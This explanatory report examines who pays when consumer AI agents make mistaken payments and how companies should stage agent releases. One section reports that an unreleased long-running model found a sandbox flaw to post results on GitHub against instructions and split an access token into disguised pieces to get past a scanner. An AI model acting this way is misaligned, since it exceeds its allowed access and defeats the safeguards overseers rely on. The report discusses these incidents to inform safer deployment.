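Wallet isn't available in Europe yet, but dots are, and Muse has reached the UK. European payment law makes the shared-password case much less likely. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, which the UK copied into its own law, requires "strong customer authentication" for most online payments. The customer must provide two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). The approval must also be linked to a particular amount and recipient.

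An agent with only a password therefore couldn't send €900 to a seller. If a bank skipped the second check, the customer would owe nothing unless they had acted fraudulently. Otherwise a customer usually loses at most €50 to an unauthorised payment, or £35 in the UK, but this limit doesn't apply if they were grossly negligent. Banks would probably argue that giving an agent a password and access to security codes sent by text is gross negligence. A customer could answer that a well-known company had invited them to do it.

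These checks protect people less once they have given standing permission. A customer can authenticate once and let a shop charge their card later without authenticating again. EU law partly compensates by allowing refunds for eight weeks if the customer hadn't agreed to an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. Someone who usually spends €40 a week at a shop could challenge a €900 charge. But this right covers only payments that the shop initiates, and it isn't obvious whether an agent that goes to the shop's checkout is acting for the shop or the customer.

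Europe has no special rule for agents' mistakes either. UK banks must refund up to £85,000 to many scam victims who sent the money themselves, but this doesn't cover the owner of the espresso machine, who wasn't scammed. In January 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened a review of how AI, including agents that act for consumers, could change personal finance. The review may lead to new rules, but it doesn't itself change who pays.

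The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which is due to cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its producer liable for some kinds of harm even without negligence. It covers the destruction of personal data but not purely financial losses like the $900, so someone whose agent deleted 15 years of family photographs might have a better claim than someone whose agent bought the wrong machine.

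### Do the people who can prevent losses pay for them?

In the US, the user usually bears the loss when an agent goes wrong. The AI company is better able to prevent these losses because it can retrain the model, redesign the approval screen and test both on thousands of purchases, which the user can't do. Users can still take some useful precautions, such as paying by credit card and not sharing their bank password, so it makes sense for them to carry part of the risk.

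Making the company pay for the agent's mistakes needn't be expensive. If one purchase in 2,000 is an unwanted $900 machine, refunding these mistakes would cost an average of 45 cents per purchase. Users would rather pay 45 cents each time than face a small chance of losing $900, and the company would have a direct reason to reduce the error rate.

False claims are the main difficulty. Suppose one buyer in 500 regretted a $900 purchase they had asked for and blamed the agent. Refunding them too would cost another $1.80 per purchase, four times the cost of refunding genuine mistakes. The record of the original request would expose many of these claims, because it would show whether the buyer ordered something or only asked a question like "what does a good espresso machine cost?" But the company that holds the record would also pay the refund, so someone else, perhaps the card issuer, should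 be able to see it.

Banks are less suited to bearing the cost. They can't see what the user asked the agent to do, and their cheapest way to avoid losses is to block every agent, including those that would help their customers. A 2024 bill in Congress, the Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, would have come close to putting the cost on banks. According to Alston & Bird (2024), consumers who handed over access to their accounts would have lost protection only if they gave it to a "natural person", meaning a human being. Someone who gave a password to an agent would have stayed protected, and banks would have had to refund many more transfers. Congress didn't pass the bill, but if it had, the announcements of October 2026 would probably have come sooner and gone further.

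US payments law may already apply to some AI companies. According to the CFPB's FAQs, a company counts as a financial institution under Regulation E if it issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers, even if it doesn't hold the consumer's account. An AI company that gave users its own way to pay from a bank account could meet this definition and have to investigate errors and refund unauthorised transfers itself. It may fall outside the definition if it relies on tokens from card networks or passwords issued by banks.

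The EU's rules for licensed payment companies split the cost more sensibly. When such a company starts a payment that the customer didn't authorise, the bank must normally refund the customer by the end of the next working day, so the customer doesn't have to work out whose software failed. The company must then compensate the bank if it was responsible, and it has to prove that its part of the transaction worked properly. An American version for agents would also need to cover payments that the user technically authorised but never asked for, because agents' most common mistakes are of this kind.

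## Is gradual public release safer than holding back?

Releasing a new agent gradually is safer than giving it to everyone at once. It is safer than holding the agent back only if faults show up while few people have it and the company can still withdraw it afterwards. An agent that only suggests purchases meets those conditions fairly easily, but one that sends money or messages unattended often doesn't, because a stage of the release can end before anyone notices what went wrong.

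### The case for release

OpenAI calls its policy "iterative deployment", which means releasing increasingly capable systems and learning from each one. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company once expected AI to become powerful in a single jump, so it treated early systems with great caution and at first withheld GPT-2, its 2019 language model. It now expects steady progress and regards real use of current systems as the best way to prepare for later ones. It also argues that gradual release gives society time to adapt.

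The best evidence that real use reveals faults comes from a model OpenAI had not released. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the model, which can work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed-off environment they ran in, but this one often kept trying. It was told to post some results only to the company's chat service, but it spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then posted them on GitHub, a public site for software. On another task, a scanner blocked it from using an access token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces to get it past the scanner.

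OpenAI's tests had missed this behaviour. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions and can pause the work, then restored access for some staff. A dot working overnight also takes many steps that look harmless one at a time, so a similar monitor could help.

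Holding back also deprives people of the agent's help. In an August essay quoted by Ortutay, Mark Zuckerberg promised everyone an agent that works around the clock on their finances, health and career. FinRegLab's *The Next Wave Arrives Factsheet* (2025) makes a more modest claim, that well-designed agents could help people make better decisions using financial data scattered across several companies. Both the factsheet and McKinsey's *The end of inertia* give the example of moving idle money into savings. Wealthy people can pay an adviser to do this, but someone with two jobs may not have a free evening to compare savings accounts.

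These examples show what agents could do, but nobody has yet measured how much they benefit users. Suppose an agent would benefit each user by $100 a year. Holding it back for six months would cost each user $50, so the delay would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than $50 of harm per user. Ordering the wrong fridge filters is unlikely to cause that much harm, but a fault that let strangers read users' email easily could.

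Another argument for public release is that people will use agents anyway. Anyone can install OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email. If OpenAI and Meta had held back, some of their customers would probably have given their passwords to an agent with fewer protections.

### People who didn't volunteer

Signal president Meredith Whittaker told Fortune (2025) that agents were an "existential threat" to secure messaging and anyone who makes apps. In an interview covered by The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*, she described agents that need access to people's messages and credit cards as a backdoor. Whittaker objects to the access itself, so releasing the same product more slowly wouldn't satisfy her.

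Gradual release also exposes people who never signed up for a trial. Fight for the Future's *AI SNITCHES* warns that this includes anyone who messages a user. Businesses face a milder version of this problem. FinRegLab's *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025) points out that companies unprepared for agents may still have to deal with their customers' agents. The restaurant booking service Resy, for example, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios.

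Even OpenAI's internal trial affected outsiders. By the time the company took down the model's GitHub post, other researchers had seen the method in it and used it in their own work. That did no obvious harm because the method was a good one, but OpenAI would have been just as unable to take back someone's home address if the model had posted one.

Holding an agent back reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because companies still use their unreleased systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that there is too little public information to tell whether companies introduce systems to their own staff in stages. Meta's employees used Muse for months before its launch, and their inboxes presumably contained many messages from people outside the company. But thousands of employees expose far fewer outsiders than millions of customers do.

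A company can also start a gradual release with uses that affect few people other than the user. An agent that buys groceries but can't read messages mostly puts its own user at risk, and that user can at least agree to it.

### How long a stage needs to last

Suppose a fault causes one purchase in 1,000 to go wrong, each user buys one thing a week, and one affected user in five complains. If the company notices the fault after 20 complaints, 100 purchases will have gone wrong. Reaching 20 complaints takes ten weeks with 10,000 users and less than two hours with 10 million.

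A smaller release limits the harm done after the company notices a problem, but it doesn't reduce the number of people harmed before then. If a fix takes two days, about three more purchases go wrong in the small release and nearly 2,900 in the large one.

Small releases help much more with faults that are likely to stay hidden for a while, such as leaked messages and small overcharges. If nobody could spot the bad purchases until a card statement arrived 30 days later, the small release would lead to about 43 of them and the large one to about 43,000.

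The stage has to last long enough for those faults to appear. OpenAI limited Wallet to Pro subscribers for 19 days. In that time, the 10,000 users in this example would have about 27 spoiled purchases and make five complaints, which probably wouldn't attract much attention.

OpenAI took much longer to release GPT-2, publishing it in four sizes over nine months while studying possible harms. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found no standard length for a release stage, but said substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

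Nine months isn't a fair standard for Wallet, because OpenAI can switch Wallet off, whereas a developer can't get a model back once people have downloaded it. But 19 days is short even for a product that is easy to withdraw, and competition discourages longer stages because a rival can sign up the waiting customers. A company could protect itself from that pressure by committing in advance to a minimum, such as 60 days between the first purchase and any expansion of access.

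A gradual release should limit how many people use the agent as well as who is eligible. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues that a system's effects depend on how easily people can use it, as well as on whether it is released. Muse was free and worked inside WhatsApp, so its first public stage reached millions of people within weeks. A waiting list could have limited that stage to 100,000 people.

### What weaker models can't teach

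OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. For example, the models before its long-running model stopped when they reached the limits of the sandbox, so another year of using them wouldn't have shown what a more persistent model would do.

This is a serious problem for consumer agents because a company can replace the model behind an agent while keeping the agent's name and permissions. A user who has trusted a dot for a year may have based that trust on a model that has since been replaced.

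But OpenAI found the fault by letting a few people use the new model under close monitoring. That supports staged release, provided the stages start again with each major new model. Repeating a ten-week trial several times a year would leave most people with an older model, which may be easier to hijack. One compromise would be to let the new model read and draft immediately but wait before letting it pay or send.

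The same case weakens the argument for testing on the public, since OpenAI learned all this from its own staff. Employees aren't typical customers and won't encounter every confusing invoice or badly designed shop, but a company should still learn what it can from them and from paid volunteers before a public release.

### Whether a company can take access back

A company that runs an agent on its own servers can update or shut down every copy, as *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out. It can't do that once the model's weights have leaked. The weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its developer first offered it as a hosted service.

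Companies have withdrawn agent features before, as when OpenAI retired Instant Checkout and Meta suspended Muse's shared conversations. But few merchants had adopted Instant Checkout, and people could manage without sharing their chats. An agent that pays five million people's bills would be much harder to switch off, because some of those people would miss payments. Companies could prepare by having the customer's bank take over regular payments if the agent stops.

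Other businesses can also refuse to deal with agents. According to Constantin, United Airlines said in November that it would block agents from booking tickets. None of these measures can recall a message that an agent has already sent.

### How to tell whether a stage taught anything

Before each stage of the release, the company should write down what it will measure and what result would halt the release. After the stage, it should publish the result and show that the new version passes a test the old one failed.

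In its account of its long-running model, OpenAI says it replayed a small set of past situations with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It gave no catch rate. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low-severity, but one was a command that would have stopped every program the model was allowed to stop, had it not timed out. An outside reviewer might have rated that command as more severe.

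What a company measures matters just as much. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) describes an agent with a $5,000 holiday budget that books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is authorised and every seller delivers what the agent ordered, so a company that counted only unauthorised payments would record the holiday as a success.

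Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, expects approval for every purchase to disappear and thinks it should, because an agent that needs it is only "a faster checkout button". If approval is going to disappear, companies should use the current stage to learn what would happen without it. They could count the baskets that users reject or correct. If users reject or correct 300 baskets in 10,000, an agent acting alone would have made roughly 300 bad purchases, minus the times people changed their minds and plus the errors they missed. If that number doesn't fall, companies have little reason to let agents buy without approval.

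The claim that society adapts is harder to test, but some evidence supports it. Apple and Signal both restricted what agents could read after the problems with Muse. They might have done so before anyone's messages were exposed if Meta had shown them privately how Muse would use its permissions.

Banks have mostly adapted by blocking agents. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that banks built their fraud defences for humans, not for agents using a customer's own login. US consumers reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, 25% more than in 2023, so older scams were already a growing problem when agents arrived.

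### Do official products replace shared passwords?

Budgeting apps faced the same problem before agents did. Many relied on screen scraping, in which software logs in with a customer's password and copies the information on the screen. In 2020, an industry group estimated that 60 to 85 million Americans used services that worked this way, according to *Open Banking* (2025). The practice has declined since then as banks have built official connections.

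Screen scraping hasn't disappeared. In a survey by American Banker, 49% of community bankers and 37% of national bankers said their institutions allowed both screen scraping and official connections. A coalition comment published by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) argued that screen scraping would end only if regulators required banks to offer an alternative. That may be too pessimistic, because American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* (2026) found large banks adopting official connections even though the federal rule was frozen. Official connections seem to reduce password sharing, but slowly, and screen scraping can survive alongside them for years.

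The evidence on agents is thinner. In Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026), Charles Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, said the brokerage had to block agents "not many" times, because people weren't using them that way for their finances, but this is only one company's experience.

OpenAI's own products give evidence for both sides. Wallet gives people a safer way to pay, but 19 days after launching it, OpenAI also let dots use saved website logins. Filling in a password from a password manager is safer than pasting it into a chat, but it may also teach people that letting an agent log in as them is normal.

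Even if official products are safer for each user, they could increase total harm by attracting more people. Suppose a million people share passwords with unvetted agents and 2% of them, or 20,000 people, lose money each year. If an official product with a 0.2% annual risk persuades half of them to switch and attracts 20 million new users, there would be about 51,000 victims a year, 40,000 of them new users. The release could still be worthwhile, since the new users would also get the benefits, but it reduces risk only for people who would otherwise have used the unvetted agents.

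OpenAI could find out which effect is larger by offering Wallet to a random half of new dot users first and comparing how many people in each half let their dot log in to a shop.

### Medicines, cars and online banking

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, has criticised AI companies for often ignoring safety protocols that other industries established long ago. Medicine perhaps has the strictest protocols. A new drug usually goes through trials of increasing size with volunteers before a regulator decides whether the company can sell it.

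Even careful testing leaves some risks to be discovered in public use. A final-stage drug trial might have 3,000 participants. If the drug seriously harms one person in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that the trial will include no cases. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after five years on sale, when a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

The comparison with drug approval is imperfect because a drug stays the same after approval, while an agent's model may change several times a year. Testing every update the way drugs are tested would be far too slow. A drug's side effects also fall mostly on the patient, so the patient's consent covers more of the risk than an agent user's does.

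Driverless cars are a closer comparison, because they too put strangers at risk. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, about three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. The state could do this because Cruise needed its permission to operate, whereas consumer agents need no such permit. Car crashes are also much easier to notice than leaked messages, so a regulator of agents would depend more on what companies told it.

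Online banking is the most encouraging example of gradual release. Wells Fargo let customers see their balances on the web in 1995 and added payments later. But US law had already limited customers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, and the bank that ran the website also held the money. With an AI agent, one company runs the agent and another holds the money, and the law is much less clear about who pays for losses.

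### Options between release and holding back

A company could start with an agent that can read a user's accounts and propose actions but not carry them out. The agent could prepare a bill payment for the user to make in their banking app, and the company could compare each proposal with what the user did. This would test the agent's judgement before it could lose any money. Letting it read accounts would still create privacy risks, and it would save users less time than an agent that can act.

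Spending caps could then rise as the company collects evidence. One simple rule would keep the cap times the error rate at 50 cents, so an agent that gets one purchase in 100 wrong could spend up to $50 at a time, and one that gets one in 1,000 wrong could spend up to $500.

To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000, the company would have to check 3,000 purchases and find no mistakes. At two minutes each, that is 100 hours of work, which any of these companies could easily do. For a $5,000 cap, it would need 30,000 purchases and 1,000 hours. A single user's record isn't enough, because an agent that made 240 purchases in a year without a mistake could still have an error rate of about 1.2%.

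Spending caps rule out some of the most useful jobs, such as booking flights, until late in the release. They also depend on the software that enforces them. But even if a cap fails, an agent using a prepaid wallet like PayBox, which Fortune compared to a purse of money, can't spend more from the wallet than the user has put in.

People can apply the same idea to their savings. Axios' *AI's threat to your money* (2026) describes how cryptocurrency owners keep everyday money in a connected wallet and long-term savings in one that stays offline. Similarly, Singapore's three largest banks began letting customers lock part of their savings in 2023 so that nobody can move it online. The locked money is deliberately hard to reach, which could be a nuisance in an emergency.

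Delaying payments helps with mistakes that people notice quickly. If users spot 60% of wrong transfers within a day, holding each payment to a new recipient for 24 hours would prevent those losses, even if the agent were no more accurate. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold suspicious payments for up to 72 extra hours. A delay wouldn't work for concert tickets and would inconvenience a plumber waiting to be paid, so it makes most sense for large transfers to new recipients.

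Incident reporting would let companies learn from one another's mistakes. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Risks of Generative AI Agents to Financial Services* warns that a failure at one provider could affect agents used by a large part of the population. A rival that has already seen the same fault could therefore help many people by reporting it. Aviation has a good model for this. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others, and the US aviation regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly.

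AI companies would worry that reporting their agents' failures could lead to lawsuits and give attackers ideas. They could report security flaws only after fixing them. They could report minor shopping errors, such as choosing the wrong filter, as monthly totals, because thousands of individual reports might make the important ones hard to find.

Outside testing before each expansion of access is probably the best way to catch serious security flaws. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes staged releases in which outside auditors and expert attackers get access before the public, and experts study the system's use at every stage. If an agent is worth $100 a year to each of 10 million people, a four-week delay for testing would cost them about $77 million, or less than $8 each, and preventing one fault like those NebuSec found in Muse could be worth much more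 than that total.

Meta paid outside researchers to look for flaws before it launched Muse, but decided for itself when the product was ready. Outside researchers would have more influence if Meta promised to publish their findings and a list of unfixed problems before widening access.
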